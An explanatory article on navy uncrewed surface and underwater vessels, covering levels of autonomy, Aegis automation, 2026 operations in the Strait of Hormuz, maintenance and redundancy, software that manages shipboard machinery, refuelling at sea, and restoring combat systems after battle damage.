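# Navy crews and autonomous systems: maintenance, restoration after combat, trust and command

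## Uncrewed vessels and human-machine teaming in today's navies

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship that operates with nobody aboard, controlled remotely or by its own software. An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) is the submerged equivalent. Navies have used both for decades, mostly in small numbers and for surveys, mine hunting and trials. They now also sail them with crewed warships under one commander, as a mixed fleet that official papers call a "hybrid fleet". GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, uses the official term for a fleet of traditional ships and submarines, large autonomous vessels, and small, expendable ones.

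The usual arguments for uncrewed vessels concern cost and danger. A hull without living space can be cheaper to buy, stay at sea longer than a crew could bear, and go where a navy would rather not send sailors. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) gives all of these reasons and adds a tactical one: a navy that spreads its sensors and missiles over many hulls loses less when one sinks. These vessels still need people to set the route and watch the screens from shore or another ship, and to fetch the vessel when something breaks.

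### Kinds of vessel

The Congressional Research Service distinguishes small uncrewed vehicles from large ones by where they are launched. Crewed ships and submarines launch the small ones to extend their own reach. Large ones leave from a pier and do jobs that might otherwise need a crewed ship.

The Corsair, a 24-foot (7.3-metre) diesel speedboat from the Texan company Saronic, is one of the smaller uncrewed vessels. It can carry 1,000 pounds over more than 1,000 nautical miles and reach 35 knots, and Saronic markets it for surveillance and logistics. Saildrones, made by the Californian company Saildrone, are slower but can watch a stretch of sea for months. A rigid wing propels each boat, and solar panels power its cameras and other sensors.

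Medium uncrewed vessels are large enough to count as ships. Sea Hunter and its successor Seahawk are slender craft with an outrigger hull on each side. Seahawk is 42 metres long and displaces 145 tons. Leidos delivered it in 2021 without weapons, mainly to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The next generation looks more like an offshore supply boat, with a long open deck aft. The US Navy asked the builders for a range of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, with up to 25 metric tons of payload in at least two 40-foot shipping containers. Depending on the containers, the same hull can serve as a missile carrier, a radio relay or a supply boat.

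Underwater vehicles range from torpedo-shaped survey craft that a few sailors can launch to the "extra-large" Orca. O'Rourke (2024), in *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles*, traces the Orca's origins alongside the larger surface programmes. OKdiario's *Primera vez, según Leidos* (2026) mentions another large vehicle, a 12-metre British uncrewed submarine that fired an American heavyweight torpedo. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so operators usually lack continuous contact with a submerged vehicle and learn what it found, or that it failed, only when it surfaces or returns.

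### One patrol, three degrees of control

Suppose a Corsair leaves a Gulf harbour at dusk to watch a shipping lane. This patrol is invented, but navies already practise or test each kind of step in it. An operator ashore controls the boat's speed and steers it by camera between the moored ships. This is remote control, and the boat goes only where the operator sends it.

Outside the breakwater, the operator draws a search area on a chart, marks waters to avoid, sets a maximum speed and hands control to the software. The software steers the boat, gives way to a tanker under the collision rules and then resumes its track. The operator watches and can step in at any time. Engineers call this supervisory control. The boat's part in it is supervised autonomy, where autonomy means the ability to choose and carry out actions without an instruction for each one.

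Around midnight, jamming cuts the radio link. The boat keeps searching under software control, stores pictures of two unlit boats, and turns for home at the hour set in its orders. Nobody can intervene during those hours, so the boat has full autonomy within the limits of its task, though people chose the area, the orders and the hour of return. When the link comes back, the operator looks at the pictures and decides whether to send the boat closer.

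The degree of autonomy describes a function at a given moment rather than the whole vessel. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) makes this point for warships by adapting a six-level scale from the car industry. At level 0 the automation only informs the operator. It handles minor parts of a task at level 1 and significant parts at level 2, while the operator keeps control. At level 3 the automation takes control and a person monitors it. At level 4 it runs without a monitor in selected environments, and at level 5 it does so everywhere. The Corsair left harbour at about level 0, then operated at level 3 during the evening and at level 4 while it was jammed.

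Frizell and Weir, of the British engineering consultancy BMT, advise designers of highly autonomous warships to avoid levels 3 and 4 where they can, because people are poor at watching a machine that seldom fails and lose skills they no longer use. The most useful part of the patrol described above took place at exactly those levels, which sits awkwardly with this advice. But Frizell and Weir are writing about a large warship with a small crew aboard, and a 24-foot boat that stops when its software can't resolve a situation endangers far fewer people.

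One public measure of how far real vessels have come along the scale is a test that the US Navy set in 2026 for competing medium vessels. According to a Navy briefing cited in The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*, the test called for roughly 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles on a single input from a control station, an average of about 14 knots. The requirement of 2,500 miles at 25 knots implies 100 hours under way, so the test covered about a quarter of the time and a seventh of the distance. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026) repeats Leidos's claim that Sea Hunter travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Pearl Harbor to San Diego, but does not report how often people intervened.

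### Teaming, automation and Aegis

Simple automation means that a machine carries out a defined process as programmed, as when an autopilot holds a heading. In human-machine teaming, people and autonomous systems divide a task and adjust to each other while doing it. In a mine hunt, for example, an underwater vehicle scans the seabed and brings back sonar images. An analyst dismisses most of the contacts as rocks and asks for a second look at four, and the vehicle's software plans a new path past those four at a better angle. The analyst, having seen that the system does badly over rippled sand, checks images of those areas more carefully.

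Older thinking divided the work permanently between people and machines. Frizell and Weir reprint the psychologist Paul Fitts's 1951 list, which assigns improvisation and judgement to people and fast, repetitive work to machines. They think the list has aged well, but they complain that designers often shut the operator out of the automated process while still depending on that person for the larger task around it.

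Navies also use "manned-unmanned teaming" more loosely, for crewed and uncrewed vessels that merely operate in the same force. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, their testimony to a Senate subcommittee in April 2026, Gassler and Trinque (2026) said that control of the sea now requires such teaming and that crewed ships would keep command of the autonomous ones in the hardest fighting. This use of the term describes how a force is organized, which is a separate matter from whether its sailors and software adjust to each other.

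Crewed warships also depend on automation. The best-known example is Aegis, the combat system used on American cruisers and destroyers and on several allied ships, including some from Japan and Spain. Aegis connects a radar with fixed, flat antennas to computers and missile launchers. When the radar detects an object, the computers track its course and speed, use rules to identify it, rank it against other threats and work out how to intercept it. The crew write rules in advance for what the system may do by itself when a track meets set conditions. In its most automatic setting, Aegis can launch at such a track unless somebody stops it.

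Any navy would accept that because a low-flying missile leaves so little time to react. A radar 15 metres above the water can see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 4.1 × (√15 + √5) ≈ 25 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, the missile covers that distance in about 83 seconds, which must be enough for detection, identification, decision and interception. A destroyer with hundreds of people aboard may therefore run its air defence at level 3 while a sailor steers the ship by hand. This arrangement is not temporary, as Shephard Media reports that the Navy intends to keep buying Aegis through fiscal 2030.

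### From trials to the Black Sea

The US Navy has launched underwater vehicles from ships and submarines since the 1990s, mainly to survey waters before an operation, according to The Cipher Brief. Surface vessels took longer. In the Ghost Fleet Overlord programme, the Pentagon turned large vessels into prototypes. One of them, Ranger, test-fired a missile in 2021. That September, the Navy set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain to bring uncrewed craft and artificial intelligence into daily patrols. GAO nonetheless judges that the Navy had limited success in turning decades of research into purchasing programmes, and blames changing leaders and competition with traditional ships for money.

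Ukraine had hardly any large warships left, so it had to adopt sea drones faster. It attacked the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with explosive drone boats in October 2022 and continued such attacks for years, the first sustained use of sea drones in combat. The boats repeatedly damaged or destroyed Russian warships and, according to gCaptain (2026), forced much of the Black Sea Fleet to leave Crimea.

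The lesson applies only partly to other fleets. Ukrainian operators steered many of these boats by video until just before impact, which is closer to remote control than to autonomy. Boats that explode on arrival also never return for repair, whereas Seahawk is supposed to come home, refuel and sail again.

### The record of 2026

The year's American operations grew out of the war with Iran, which began in February and led both sides to contest the Strait of Hormuz. Task Force 59 began deploying Corsairs there in late March.

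At about 3 a.m. on 9 June, an Army Apache helicopter went down off Oman. A Corsair, an uncrewed boat, picked up its two aviators and carried them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them aboard. MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026), carrying Reuters' account, quotes a spokesman for Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, as saying that the rescue took about two hours and that the boat was used because it was close and capable. All these details come from the command. Hindustan Times' *From patrol to rescue* suggests that the boat's all-round sensors "likely" helped to find the men, but this is a guess. The quoted statements do not cover how much of the approach an operator steered, so the rescue shows that the boat was useful but provides little evidence about its autonomy.

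On 12 July three Corsair sea drones struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas, Iran's main naval base on the strait. Central Command announced the strike the next day, calling it the first American use of sea drones in combat, and released a video of rising smoke. Military Times and gCaptain both relied on that announcement, and neither had an independent assessment of the damage. The video makes it plausible that the boats reached the port. Beyond the command's statements, it is not known what they destroyed or whether any others failed on the way.

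The mine clearance in the Strait of Hormuz is better documented and more disputed. Central Command said in April that underwater drones would help open a passage. Asia Today's *美해군, 호르무즈 해협 기뢰 제거에 해상 드론 투입* lists Kingfish and Knifefish underwater vehicles and surface drones with a mine-hunting sonar, and cites experts who expected surveying a lane to take days instead of weeks. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, later said the Navy had cleared the strait without exposing its minehunting ships and crews, and that the work would have been impossible without underwater drones.

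Cao's claim may hold for the minehunting ships, but divers took a good deal of the risk. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen, 2026) draws on Financial Times reporting to describe a four-month operation, mostly at night. Robotic craft searched the seabed, and small teams of divers could then swim to a suspected mine and attach a charge. Robotic craft could also destroy mines themselves. Shipping executives were confident about the southern route near Oman but less so about the rest of the strait. The number of mines is uncertain. The International Maritime Organization spoke of about 80, while the reporting cites a single confirmed sighting. *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the Royal Navy, preparing for a multinational clearance, put a new underwater mine-disposal system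 aboard the support ship Lyme Bay in June.

On 29 September the US Navy ordered 30 medium unmanned surface vessels (MUSVs), ten each from Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Saronic, at an average of $40 million. It expects the first before the end of fiscal 2027, according to Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026).

Seahawk joined the carrier Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts after practice that included refuelling behind a destroyer. Cao confirmed the deployment on 14 October and called it the first deployment of a large uncrewed surface vessel with a carrier strike group. Sources differ on when it began. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* reports that the carrier left San Diego on 8 October, The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026)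 reports that the group left in late September, and Leidos announced the deployment on 8 September. Leidos may have counted the exercises before departure as part of the deployment. Cao also invited his audience to imagine "more guns out there", but the Navy has not published Seahawk's equipment and Leidos does not claim that it carries weapons.

### How many vessels

Published targets for the American fleet disagree, largely because they count different things. The baseline for comparison is the 30-year shipbuilding plan that the Navy released on 11 May 2026. Defense One's *Drone boats make debut in Navy's 30-year shipbuilding plan* (2026) and The Washington Times (2026) report its main figures. Two other targets come from ExecutiveBiz and from Collins's *All About the Navy's MUSV* (2026).

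| Number | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | Medium surface vessels to buy by 2031 (May plan) | Defense One |
| 63 | All uncrewed vessels to buy over five years (May plan) | The Washington Times |
| 83 | Uncrewed vessels in a fleet of 450 in 2031 (May plan) | Defense One |
| 72 | Medium surface vessels in service in 2056 (May plan) | Defense One |
| 36 | Medium surface vessels to acquire in fiscal 2026 | Collins |
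| 36 | Medium surface vessels to field by the end of fiscal 2027 | ExecutiveBiz |
| 30 | Uncrewed surface vessels in the Indo-Pacific by 2030, up from four | Military Times |

The first two figures agree, since the plan adds 16 extra-large underwater vehicles to the 47 surface vessels, making 63. The 83 is harder to explain because it exceeds those five years of purchases by 20, and vessels ordered in 2031 would hardly be in service that year. The Navy must therefore be counting vessels from other budgets, most likely the 30 ordered in September, whose money reportedly came from a separate 2025 law. That order, placed the day before fiscal 2026 ended, was also six short of the 36 that Collins gives for the year. If the first of the 30 arrive only towards the end of fiscal 2027, ExecutiveBiz's date looks unachievable. The Indo-Pacific figure covers only one region, so it does not conflict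 with the others. As for the 72, footnotes in the plan mark everything beyond the first five years as under review.

Buying vessels is easier than maintaining them. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group, told Defense One that the plan enlarges the fleet by about a third while its upkeep costs seem to rise only with inflation.

### After the fight

An hour after a missile attack, a destroyer operating with two medium uncrewed vessels might have lost one of its four radar faces, leaving Aegis to track with the other three. One uncrewed vessel might respond by radio but report a position 300 metres from where the destroyer's radar places it. The other might not respond at all. The cause could be a broken antenna or a flooded engine room, and nobody is aboard to check.

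After battle damage, someone has to find out what still works, possibly with damaged instruments. Functions then have to be restored, perhaps by a makeshift route long before anyone can repair the equipment. An officer also has to decide what each recovered system may do, since switching it back on does not show which tasks are safe. For example, a vessel whose position is uncertain might be safe to send home across open water but dangerous to keep in formation at night. Frizell and Weir point out that battle damage is also the most likely cause of a sudden handover from automation to people, who may not have been following the task and may be out of practice at it.

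## Maintaining vessels that sail without a crew

A warship's crew spends much of every voyage on small mechanical jobs. Engineers clean oil filters, replace leaking seals and listen for bearings that sound wrong. Other sailors scrape off rust, test the radar and investigate any report of smoke. A trained sailor with the right spare part can do most of these jobs quickly, but several become serious problems if nobody does them for a month.

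Dan Justice, a US Navy officer on a fellowship at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, lists the routine jobs that medium and large uncrewed vessels need in *Broken Drone, Far from Home* (2026). He warns against generalising from small aerial drones, which have simple electric motors or fly only once. The table adds leaks and fires to his list, and its right-hand column gives common marine engineering substitutes rather than the equipment of any one vessel.

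| Job | If nobody does it | Common substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Clean or change filters | Engines starve or wear quickly | Paired filters that switch over automatically |
| Replace O-rings and gaskets | Oil, fuel or water leaks slowly | Valves that shut off the leaking line, and a spare pump |
| Control rust, swap anodes (metal blocks that corrode in place of the hull) | Hull and fittings waste away | Larger anodes and tougher coatings |
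| Remove barnacles and algae | Drag rises and range falls | Antifouling paint, then cleaning in port |
| Calibrate sensors | Positions drift, contacts go unseen | Software that compares one sensor with another |
| Stop leaks | Compartments flood | Water alarms, automatic pumps, sealed compartments |
| Put out small fires | The engine room burns out | Heat detectors and a gas or water-mist system |

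Most of these substitutes do only part of what a sailor does. For example, a gas system can smother an engine-room fire, but it can't find insulation smouldering behind a panel or replace the burnt cable. Designers can therefore make the machinery last longer, let software work around its faults, or arrange for people and robots to visit. Vessels usually combine all three.

### Building the vessel to outlast its voyage

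Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, asked industry for "sustainment designed before steel is bent" in a 2026 speech quoted in *Without Logistics and Infrastructure, the U.S. Isn't Combat Ready* (Davis, 2026). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon, had started the most radical attempt at this, the No Manning Required Ship programme (NOMARS), in 2020.

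Earlier large uncrewed vessels were mostly converted supply ships, and sailors went along on their 2023 Pacific voyage to make sure the systems ran properly, according to Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant* (2025). DARPA's NOMARS program allowed nobody aboard at sea, even for refuelling. According to DARPA's *The No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) program kicks off trade space analysis* (2020), designers had to balance getting the best performance from a hull that no longer had to house people against keeping it running on long voyages without a crew. Spare machinery takes up some of the space that bunks and a galley would have filled.

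In 2022 DARPA chose the Defiant design from the company Serco. It spreads power generation over several units, backs them with large batteries and puts the propellers on pods. The design relies on graceful degradation, which means that parts may fail one by one while the ship keeps a useful level of performance. According to DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022), the ship should still meet all its requirements at 15 knots or more after a year at sea, whatever has failed by then.

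Defiant's top speed is about 20 knots, and the power needed to propel a hull like this rises roughly with the cube of its speed. At 15 knots it needs about (15/20)³ ≈ 42% of full propulsion power, so the ship could lose more than half of that power and still reach the speed needed to pass. Serco makes the ship more reliable by accepting a lower speed late in the voyage.

Published accounts of the target differ. In TWZ's *Defiant Drone Ship Gets Closer To Months-Long DARPA At Sea Demonstration* (2025), Ryan Maatta, a marine engineering manager at Serco, described it as a year at sea with 90% availability, whereas Naval News reports 90% reliability. Availability is the share of time a ship can do its job, so 90% allows about 36 days out of action in the year. Reliability is the chance of finishing the year without a disabling failure. A ship could meet either target and miss the other. Maatta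 also told TWZ that Defiant had met its requirements, but the ship was still in dockside trials, so he can only have meant that its design met them.

The sea trials began in September 2025. Defiant, which is 55 metres long and weighs 240 metric tons unloaded, sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington State to Port Hueneme in California in five days, at an average of about 9 knots. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log of the trials, reports that the vessel then came close to 20 knots, docked several times using its own software and covered another 1,000 miles before the end of the month. Engineers spent the winter at Long Beach making changes to improve its reliability. It returned to the water in February 2026, and by 27 March it was in acceptance trials for its navigation and machinery-control software.

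The 2022 plan called for a three-month demonstration. The log up to that March entry contains no voyage that long, and the longest passage with a stated duration took five days. The winter's changes were to be expected, since a demonstrator is meant to reveal weak parts. Defiant has shown that it can cross open water with nobody aboard, but that is much easier than lasting a year.

New equipment will make Defiant's reliability record harder to interpret. Seapower's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026) carries a November press release from Arc, a boat company that is to supply the ship's electrical system. Arc gives the ship's endurance without a crew as up to 90 days instead of a year, though it may be describing the demonstration rather than the design. Hyliion, which makes generators, has also announced that the Navy's research office selected Defiant as a candidate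 for trials of four new 200-kilowatt units. If engineers replace the generators and the wiring between them, the old machinery's trouble-free hours will be weak evidence of how reliable the new machinery is.

Individual engines have a better record over a shorter period. According to TechRadar's *The US Navy is powering drone ships with Rolls-Royce engines*, the Navy has approved two families of engines for up to 30 days without people aboard, and the larger type completed two 720-hour (30-day) tests. These results are encouraging, but an engine with only an 80% chance of lasting 30 days would pass both tests 64% of the time. Running for a year is also much harder than running for a month. If the risk stays constant, an engine with a 98% chance of getting through any one month has a 78% chance of getting through twelve.

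The best recent British figure, more than 100 hours, is close to Defiant's five days. ACUA Ocean's vessel PIONEER spent that time off Plymouth in June 2026, in waves above two metres, and nobody had to touch it. MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* (2026) gives the company's account, in which operators ashore controlled the boat throughout.

### Three generators instead of two

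Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vessel needs two working generators to complete its voyage and that each has an 80% chance of lasting. If the vessel carries no spare, both must last, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

With three generators, the vessel succeeds if all of them last or if exactly one fails. The chance that all last is 0.8³ = 51.2%. Any one of the three could fail, so the chance of exactly one failure is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The total chance of success is therefore 89.6%. A fourth generator would raise it to 97.3%, a much smaller gain than the third provides for the same added weight and space.

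This multiplication works only if the failures are independent, meaning that one generator's failure doesn't make another's more likely. A missile that hits the engine room can disable all three at once. If that happens on one voyage in ten, the chance of success falls to 0.9 × 89.6% ≈ 81%, and adding more generators in the same room could not raise it above 90%.

Separating the generators helps more. Suppose each has its own compartment and the same hit, early in the voyage, destroys only one. The other two then have a 64% chance of both lasting, so the overall figure is 0.9 × 89.6% + 0.1 × 64% ≈ 87%.

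In peacetime, too, dirty fuel from a shared tank, weed in a shared cooling-water intake or a bad software update can stop every generator on board. Putting the generators in separate compartments protects them against a missile hit, but dirty fuel can still reach all of them.

### Letting software run the machinery

A spare generator is useful only if it is switched on at the right moment, which on a British warship is the marine engineering officer's job. Artificial Chief Engineer (ACE), a Rolls-Royce concept, would do the officer's job on an uncrewed vessel and advise the officer on a crewed one. Mansor's *Human-machine teaming for Artificial Chief Engineer* explains how an early version worked and how experienced Royal Navy staff reacted to it in a British defence research programme that ended around 2022.

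ACE receives the mission's demands from a commander or planning software, such as how much power the ship will need and whether endurance matters more than speed. A health-monitoring system provides data on the condition of each machine, and the ship's ordinary automation provides data on which machines are running. ACE compares what the machinery can deliver with what the mission requires, chooses which engines and generators to run, and sends the plan to the automation, which carries it out. ACE repeats this assessment continuously.

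The test ship was a simulated 8,000-tonne destroyer with a gas turbine, four diesel generators and two electric propulsion motors. If, for example, the ship were cruising on three diesels and the monitoring system detected that one was overheating, software of this kind could start the fourth, move the electrical load to it, stop the overheating one and warn the commander that no diesel remained in reserve.

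Such software repairs nothing, so the hot diesel still has its fault. The software uses up spare capacity that the builders provided, and a vessel without spares gains little from it. Defiant's "self-healing" electrical system, as Arc describes it, probably has the same limit. A system of that type can cut off a faulty section and feed the rest by another route, but the faulty section stays out of service until someone replaces it. Arc also promises remote start-up of high-voltage equipment that once needed a technician, which would remove one reason to go aboard. Defiant's design also includes health-monitoring software from the company Metron. Naval News' *DARPA's NOMARS program looks to chart a course for future uncrewed vessels* (2023) likens this software to a "digital chief engineer".

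Mansor tried three ways of dividing the decision between the software and a person. In "Information Only" mode, ACE acts and shows the operator what it has done. In "Veto Option Available" mode, it waits for a set time and then acts unless the operator objects. In "Approval Required" mode, it does nothing until the operator agrees.

The Royal Navy participants found most of ACE's decisions logical when they only had to watch. When they had to approve or veto a plan, they found that the screen gave them too little information and was hard to interpret quickly. The layout was the same in every mode apart from the extra buttons, and Mansor suggests that people may need more explanation when they have the final say. Giving the software less freedom therefore made the display harder to design. Too few people took part for the results to be statistically significant. Each episode lasted about fifteen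 minutes, so the study doesn't show how an operator would cope weeks into an uneventful voyage.

The choice between these modes matters most when the radio link fails. A system that waits for approval would leave the hot diesel running until contact returned, while a system with a veto period would act once the period ran out. A vessel that may be out of contact for hours needs one of the two modes that don't wait for approval for anything urgent.

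### Refuelling at sea

These vessels still need fuel from outside, however good their machinery and software are. On 11 September 2026 the destroyer USS Chafee refuelled Seahawk from astern. Seahawk is the medium vessel that later deployed with a carrier. Barrett reports for Military Times that people had to be aboard Seahawk for the refuelling. The Navy had tried the method in April with Seahawk and the oiler USNS Guadalupe.

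Putting people aboard an uncrewed vessel for even an hour affects its whole design. DARPA's *Automated fueling-at-sea test completed for unmanned surface vehicle program* (2024) points out that designers must then provide for their safety, and that moving them between vessels in rough seas or high winds can be dangerous. Sending sailors aboard each time the vessel needs fuel therefore exposes some of them to danger, which a navy may have bought uncrewed vessels to avoid.

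NOMARS developed a refueling method that needs people only on the supplying ship. Its crew takes a lead line from the receiving vessel, sends a fuel probe across, connects it to a receiver there and starts pumping. The first test, in 2024, used two older uncrewed vessels. Both had people aboard for the test, but those on the receiving vessel only watched. Defiant repeated the procedure as the receiving vessel in September 2025, with nobody aboard. Both tests pumped water instead of fuel, so they demonstrated the connection without risking a fuel spill.

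Small uncrewed boats may be able to refuel at sea using a floating dock. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out a System to Refuel USVs at Sea* describes a trial off Virginia in which the support ship USNS Vindicator towed a dock made by Sealartec. The dock catches the boat and holds it while a probe transfers diesel. The team ran about 100 docking cycles, with generally favourable results, and transferred a total of about 400 gallons (1,500 litres). That averages about four gallons a cycle, so the trial is better evidence about docking than about filling tanks.

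The team identified latency, the delay between an operator's command and the boat's response, as one problem. A boat approaching at 4 knots covers about 2 metres a second, so with a half-second delay it is a metre further on than the operator thinks, which matters at the mouth of a narrow dock. The Navy laboratory behind the trial eventually wants the boat to drive itself into the dock, so that no command has to cross the radio link during the last few metres.

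These robotic systems deliver fuel but do not service the machinery. A robot that could change a filter or find a leaking gasket would need space to move around the engine room. Defiant's designers saved space by leaving out the passageways people would use, which may also keep out larger repair robots.

### The case for repair ports overseas

An uncrewed vessel has to go to port to fix any fault that it can't work around or leave for later. Justice imagines an uncrewed underwater vehicle that develops a fault in the Banda Sea, in eastern Indonesia, in 2028. It has to travel 3,000 miles to Yokosuka, Japan, which takes 15 days, and a Chinese carrier slips past while it is away. He argues that the Navy should prepare a network of smaller repair sites before it needs them, because uncrewed vessels carry nobody who can repair them on station, ports in the United States are too far away, and the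 large American bases overseas are vulnerable to attack.

The premise about repair on station is true of the vessel itself, but it doesn't establish how often the vessel needs help. A ship might go home for each service if it needed one only once a year, but not if it needed one every 30 days. Given Defiant's record so far, Justice can reasonably assume an interval nearer 30 days. He could give more weight to help from nearby ships. If people can board Seahawk to handle a fuel hose, a technician could board it to change a filter, at least in calm weather and with a crewed ship close by. That helps a vessel sailing with a carrier group far more than one scouting alone in the Banda Sea.

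For the larger vessels at least, distance is more a problem of time than of fuel. Naval Technology gives Defiant a range of 7,000 nautical miles, enough for most Pacific crossings. But the hypothetical underwater vehicle needs 30 days to reach Yokosuka and return, not counting the maintenance itself. If such vehicles patrol for 60 days between services, the Navy must own three to keep two on station. With a port three days away, eleven would keep ten on station. The time lost to travel is the strongest part of the argument, and it holds even if nobody attacks a base.

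To show that large bases are vulnerable, Justice cites Iran's hundreds of strikes on American and partner bases with cheap drones, and a Ukrainian strike on the dry docks that serve Russia's Baltic Fleet. These cases show that distance from the front no longer protects a repair yard. A small port isn't necessarily safer, because cheap drones can reach it too and it may have no air defences. Dispersal helps if an enemy has to search many ports and gains little from hitting any one of them.

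Two of the sites Justice proposes, Cairns in Australia and Lombrum in Papua New Guinea, lie beyond what he calls the primary range of Chinese cruise and medium-range missiles. Ports that far back are often also further from the patrol areas, so the longer journey uses up some of the time that forward repair should save. Justice accepts that the location will depend on the tactical situation in each case.

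Small ports suit uncrewed vessels in other ways. Many of these vessels can enter harbours that are too shallow for a destroyer, and they bring no crew of 300 for the port to feed and house. But other countries dispute the United States' claim that its uncrewed vessels have the same immunity from foreign authority as its warships. A coastal state might insist on a local pilot, or a customs officer might board a vessel with no crew there to object, so the Navy would have to send guards as well as mechanics.

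Paperwork can delay maintenance as much as mechanical problems can. In another of his imagined cases, a surface vessel reaches Singapore for a routine oil-filter change, then waits weeks for the technicians to get visas and the parts to clear customs. An agreement with the host country would help.

Justice leaves open whether sailors or contractors should do the work. Contractors would spare the Navy the cost of new units and training schools, but manufacturers' property rights can prevent sailors from doing even basic troubleshooting. In one compromise he suggests, contractors run the sites and store the parts, while sailors arrive shortly before the vessel, repair it and leave.

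### Repair or replace

Cheap vessels can instead be run until they fail and then replaced. Military planners call a craft "attritable" if it costs so little that a commander can afford to lose it. The title of a U.S. Navy panel on the lessons of Ukraine referred to moving from "exquisiteness to attritability". Replacing vessels requires fewer mechanics and foreign ports than maintaining them, and each new batch can carry better software. Ukraine's explosive boats are an extreme case, since they are built to be destroyed in the attack.

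The vessel's price settles much of the dispute. Suppose, purely for illustration, that sending a team and parts to a small port costs $250,000 a visit. For one of the medium vessels the Navy ordered in September at an average of $40 million, a visit would cost about 0.6% of the purchase price, and nobody would scrap the vessel to avoid that expense. For a $500,000 speedboat, two visits would cost as much as a new one. Justice largely concedes the point by exempting small and single-use drones from his argument.

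Even a navy that replaces its vessels needs a pier or warehouse overseas, with people to keep the stock in working order. The first of the vessels ordered in September may not arrive until late 2027, so a quick replacement must already exist and be stored near the patrol area, where it will deteriorate. War on the Rocks' *Replicator 3 Should Be the Sustainment Revolution* (2025) makes this argument about the Pentagon's programme for thousands of cheap drones, and points to the rust on reserve ships in Virginia's James River.

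Budgets tend to leave out that support. a16z, a venture-capital firm that stands to profit from selling a solution, repeats a warning from GAO, the congressional auditor, that the Navy's plans didn't account for the infrastructure that uncrewed systems need. The firm puts the purchase at 21 systems for about $4.3 billion, or roughly $205 million each, which makes them too expensive to discard when a seal wears out.

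Defiant's builders compromised between the two policies. The ship's main components are modules that a yard can replace with the equipment it uses for yachts. If a generator fails, technicians can swap it and send the ship back to sea while technicians at a factory decide whether the old one is worth repairing. The port needs a crane and spare generators, but few people who know how to rebuild them.

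## Restoring automated combat systems aboard a damaged warship

A crewed warship carries engineers and technicians who can start work on battle damage within seconds. Their immediate aim is restoration, which means getting a function such as radar tracking working again by any available means, even if only in part. Repair means mending or replacing the damaged equipment. If fire burns through the cable between a radar and its computers, sailors might restore tracking within an hour by running a spare cable along a passageway. The repair comes much later, when a shipyard replaces the burnt cable and the watertight seals around it.

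An Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in May 1987. According to Dean's *U.S. Navy Salvage and Battle Damage Response*, the repair ship USS Acadia restored Stark's communications and navigation while a shipyard in Bahrain worked on the structure. Stark left for Florida on 3 July, and Ingalls Shipbuilding then spent ten months on permanent repairs.

GAO's *Navy Ships* (2021) defines the US Navy's term "battle damage repair" as essential work, possibly improvised, that is done quickly in a hostile environment to return equipment to temporary service. GAO divides the response to damage into three phases. The crew first controls the damage, salvage teams then help keep the ship afloat, and a shipyard later makes more permanent repairs. A crew that wants its combat system back during the battle has to restore it in the first phase, while other sailors are still fighting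 fires.

### From the fire to the radar screen

Suppose a missile hits a destroyer amidships. It starts a fire, breaks a seawater pipe and cuts power to the forward half of the ship, but leaves the forward radar undamaged. The crew still has a lot to do before that radar can guide a missile.

Crews deal with fire and flooding first because both spread. They shut the doors and ventilation around the burning compartments, cool the surrounding bulkheads so that the heat doesn't ignite the next room, and pump out the water. They also try to keep the ship level. Middaugh and Pitrof (2025), in *Case Studies in Damage Control*, trace this practice to the German navy before the First World War, which drilled its crews to keep a damaged ship upright so that its guns could keep firing effectively. Electricians may have to switch off undamaged equipment near the fire, including working sensors.

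The crew restores power next, although the pumps may need it before the crew can finish controlling the flooding. When the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts struck an Iranian mine in April 1988, the explosion tore a 21-foot (6.4-metre) hole in its side and damaged three of its four diesel engines. According to GAO, the crew started the fourth engine, which restored power and the pumps. Stabilising the ship took seven hours in all. On the imaginary destroyer, electricians would test the surviving cables for damage and then send power to the forward half of the ship by another route, using portable cables if necessary.

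The radar now has electricity, but it also needs chilled water to carry away the heat from its transmitters and computers. Suppose the cabinets weigh 400 kilograms, need about 0.5 kilojoules to warm each kilogram by one degree, and give off 20 kilowatts. Without cooling, they warm by 20 / (400 × 0.5) = 0.1°C a second, or 6°C a minute. If they can tolerate a rise of 30°C, the radar has five minutes before it must shut down. A cracked pipe 40 metres away can therefore disable an undamaged radar. If only some of the cooling plants survive, engineers can stop cooling the living quarters and send the remaining chilled water to the combat system.

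Technicians then reconnect the data network and restart the computers. A modern warship's radar, computers and launchers sit in different parts of the hull, and each may work while no data passes between them. After the restart, the crew has to check that the software has loaded the right settings, including the rules for what the system may do by itself, since a computer that reverts to outdated rules could fire when it shouldn't.

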